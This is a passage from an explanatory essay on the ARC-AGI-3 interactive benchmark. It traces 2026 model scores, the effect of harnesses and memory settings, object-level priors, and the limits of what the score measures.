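or about 17% for the game. Even with very few actions, it couldn't score more than 10/15, because it missed the last level. The benchmark score is the mean over all games. In official tests, a run ends when the agent has used five times the human number of actions on a level, so a slow success earns about 4% and anything slower earns nothing.

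The foundation originally used the second-best person's result as the baseline, which was harder to match than the present one. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the original baseline depended too much on luck, because in at least one level an early choice could rule out the shortest route.

### From below 1% to 100%

The winner of a 2025 preview competition was a convolutional network that learned which actions would change the picture. It scored 12.58% on three hidden games, largely by trying many actions to find a winning combination. The leading language models scored far lower on the full benchmark when it came out in March 2026.

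The table shows official scores on the semi-private games. A harness is the software around a language model that supplies its inputs, memory and tools. The standard harness gives every model the same simple prompt and lets it carry notes from one turn to the next. The last column gives a higher official score where one exists.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Higher official score |
|---|---|---|---|
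| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| About June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The score for Opus 5 comes from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), and the higher scores for the last three models come from ARC Prize's *Results* page. The standard scores for those three come from Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026), which covers the results the foundation released on 4 December. According to ARC Prize, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels.

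ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the foundation made a small change to its standard prompt during this period, explicitly inviting models to keep notes. This may have helped later models, but the increase from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra came after the change.

Open systems score below the best commercial models but well above what those models scored in July. In the foundation's 2026 competition, entries had to run offline on limited hardware. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56%, and that the main prize of $700,000 remains unclaimed. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another open system, which scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard using one graphics processor for nine hours. That leaderboard is separate from the 25 public games.

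Frieder's system uses Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open language model. The agent tests its ideas about a game with short batches of actions. It then writes confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful scripts to files, so that they remain available when its working memory fills up. It doesn't train on the test games or use a learned exploration policy. The paper attributes the score to many design and training choices rather than any single component.

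### Seeing objects was not enough

The early models' failures suggest that finding the objects was not the main difficulty. ARC Prize read 160 records of these models' play and reasoning for *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on the semi-private games and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. A common failure was to understand what an action did in one place but build a false theory of the whole game around it. Other failures were borrowing an unsuitable idea from a familiar game and completing an early level without learning the rule needed later.

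Opus 4.8 came next. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that it read the games "as objects & systems, not pictures", yet it scored only 1.5%. Despite its perfect object data, EMPA had likewise failed at many games without its exploration or parts of its planning.

The older benchmark, ARC-AGI-2, consists of static puzzles that also rely on objects and geometry. In ARC Prize's results from October and November 2026, two smaller models scored much higher on it than on ARC-AGI-3. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2 and 5.8% on ARC-AGI-3, while Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% and 2.6%. A model can therefore be good at inferring rules about objects from examples and still be unable to discover rules by acting. Part of the gap may come from ARC-AGI-3's scoring, which gives slow players almost no credit.

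The ARC-AGI-3 paper gives a more direct test of perception. In a variant of one public game, Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one that Duke University researchers built. The harness used the same grid, so the model must have been able to read it adequately. In another game, the model scored 0% with or without the harness. The foundation concluded that hand-built harnesses help with games their designers have seen but may not transfer to others.

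### Remembering the game

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness deleted a model's private reasoning after every action, so the model could see its past moves and brief notes but not the reasoning behind them. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell, the record had room for at most 42 frames. The human baseline for the sixth level of one public game is about 50 actions, so a model could lose access to the start of a level before reaching the end.

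OpenAI made two changes, neither of which involved objects. It kept the private reasoning, and it replaced deletion with compaction, which summarises a long record so that the model can continue from the summary. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text. Although OpenAI has an obvious interest in showing that its model can beat the official score, the result is plausible, because a player who must work out the game again every turn will waste actions.

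Chollet accepted settings of this kind if every customer can use them and no one developed them for the benchmark. The Decoder, a technology news site, also reports that he is concerned about comparing companies that use different settings, but considers such comparisons acceptable if the settings and costs are clear.

ARC Prize later tested GPT-6 Astra with the standard harness and with a provider adapter, which preserves the model's reasoning state between turns and compacts long conversations. The table shows scores on the semi-private games at different levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it answers.

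| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |

More thinking helped a lot with the standard harness but hardly at all with the adapter. With the standard harness, it also cut the cost from $48,090 at medium effort to $26,098 at maximum, because a model that thought more took fewer actions.

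TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that the model still scored 96.7% with the adapter when its reasoning effort was set to none. That setting should leave little private reasoning to preserve, so the adapter probably helps in other ways too, such as by keeping a better record of the game. In games the model solved with both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) with the adapter.

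TNW also warns against the widely circulated comparison of GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because the two scores come from different harnesses. With the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%.

The model itself still matters a great deal. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the easier public games with retained reasoning and compaction, while GPT-6 Astra scored at least 96.7% on harder games with similar help. OpenClaw, a general agent, had memory and could run code, but scored only 5.2% on the public games in May 2026. That score comes from ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, where researchers report their own results.

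### Writing the rules as a program

Many harnesses also tell the model how to represent the game. Schema, for instance, makes a model name the objects, write their rules as a program and use that program to plan. It sharply raised scores on the public games. Such harnesses usually also change the model's memory, tools and instructions, so the improvement may not come from object-level structure alone.

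Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, separated the effects of some of these changes. His earlier agent, which wrote and checked a program for each game, had scored 99% on the public games. To find out which parts mattered, he compared four versions of a coding agent, all of which could save files and run Python.

The simplest version had to keep a written description of how the game worked. The next also had to maintain a program that simulated the game. The third was regularly prompted to simplify its program by replacing special cases with shared rules. The last also had to check the program by replaying its past actions and reproducing every recorded frame exactly. If the program predicted that a block would stop at a wall but the recorded block had passed through, the mismatch showed that the rule was wrong before the agent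 took another action.

Rodionov ran each version once on all 25 public games, with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 at two levels of reasoning effort. A stronger model or more reasoning improved every version, often by more than the versions differed from one another. With GPT-5.5, the version with only a written description did better than the one that also had to maintain a program. Prompts to simplify helped in three of the four combinations of model and reasoning effort. The version with exact checks always scored highest, sometimes narrowly, but used far more computation.

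These results suggest that testing a theory against past observations helps more than writing it as a program. But each version played each game only once, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. The version that tested its theories also received ready-made templates and tools, which may account for some of its lead.

With the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, the version with exact checks completed every public level and scored about 99%. At maximum effort, the version with only a written description also completed every level, using 41% fewer actions than the human baseline, so a near-perfect score didn't require a program that simulates the game. The same model had scored 13.3% on these games with the official harness and 38.3% with OpenAI's two settings, retained reasoning and compaction, so those settings alone were not enough for a near-perfect score. Rodionov warns that GPT-5.6 Sol came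 out after the games, and that the result applies only to the public set.

A plain record of the past can provide much of the same benefit. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, stores the full history outside the model and retrieves only the parts it needs. Its developers report that this method matched the scores of Schema and another specialised harness while using 4.2 to 5.8 times fewer billed tokens. The method did not require the agent to build a model of the game, but the agent still wrote 734 scripts over 25 games.

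Scores on the public games need particular caution because a harness designer can study those games first. To demonstrate the problem, the foundation released a harness that scores 100% on them by replaying human solutions.

### Learned knowledge or symbolic models?

These results may mean that general training supplied the object knowledge, so designers don't have to build it in, as Sutton's bitter lesson would predict. The standard prompt contains only a statement that the model is playing a game, an instruction to win, and the reply format, yet Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% with the standard harness. Frieder's system also did well with an open general-purpose language model. Nobody gave these systems knowledge of walls, containers or pushing through a list of objects or a language of rules like EMPA's.

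Another reading is based on how the models play. ARC Prize observed that GPT-6 Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact symbolic world models. Like EMPA, it represented the mechanics as logical rules, and it invented its own shorthand to track the game and plan. If general training leads a model to the same kind of representation, that supports Lake and colleagues' view that objects and explicit causal rules are a good way to think about a new game.

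The evidence for this second reading is weaker because it relies mainly on what models write, which may not determine what they do. For example, some of Botos and colleagues' reasoning models repeated detours that they had identified as unnecessary. A better test would stop a model from writing rules while leaving its memory intact. Rodionov's experiment doesn't do this, since even the simplest version had to keep a written theory of the game. It only compares two ways of expressing a theory.

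Both readings may be right. A model could learn from general data how to describe games in terms of objects and rules, and then need that description to plan well. In that case, the results would support using an object-level prior to represent games, but not the claim that engineers must supply it.

Designers working with smaller models still build in some ideas about objects. ARC Prize describes a mid-year competition entry that used the open model Gemma-4-31B with fixed rules for exploration. The system favoured clicking small, rare-coloured shapes that looked like buttons. If clicking one type of object never changed anything, it stopped clicking that type for the rest of the level. These rules resemble the human priors that distinct things are worth exploring and that similar things behave alike. They can spare a weak model many wasted actions, but they would mislead it in a game where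 the important object is large and common.

### What the score leaves out

The grid makes perception unusually easy. Every cell has one of 16 colours, without shadows, blur or camera movement, and a short program can find connected patches of the same colour. Grouping patches into objects can still take thought, since one object may have several colours and two objects may touch, but it is much easier than finding a transparent cup on a cluttered table. The games also don't advance while the model thinks. High scores therefore don't show that these models could control a robot or keep track of objects in realistic video. On IntPhys 2, which uses such video, GPT-6 Astra was still about 20 points behind people.

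Companies also disclose little about how they trained their models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, but lists no training games. When Claude Opus 5 set a record in July, The Decoder wrote that Anthropic hadn't explained the improvement and that targeted data and reinforcement learning were plausible causes.

The foundation had already seen signs of this problem with its older puzzles, which represent colours as numbers. Its test prompt didn't mention ARC or explain which number meant which colour, but Gemini 3 still correctly referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta in its reasoning. The foundation took this as strong evidence that the model had trained on a lot of ARC data.

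A model is unlikely to have simply memorised the private ARC-AGI-3 games, but a company could generate thousands of similar games and train a model on those. A model that did well because of this training would still have learned about objects from data, without built-in structure. However, it would have learned by practising this kind of game, as the networks in meta-learning experiments do, and its skill might not extend much further.

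Finally, the score counts only actions in the game, so a person can think for several minutes and a model can write thousands of words without losing points. GPT-6 Astra's best run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games. The foundation paid its human testers at most about $21 per game, based on an average of nine games tried per session.

ARC-AGI-3 also doesn't count experience gained before the test. An adult tester has spent decades handling solid things and has probably played other games, while a model has trained on more text and images than anyone could see in a lifetime. The benchmark measures how efficiently each uses that experience in a new game, so it can't show which needed less experience to learn about objects.
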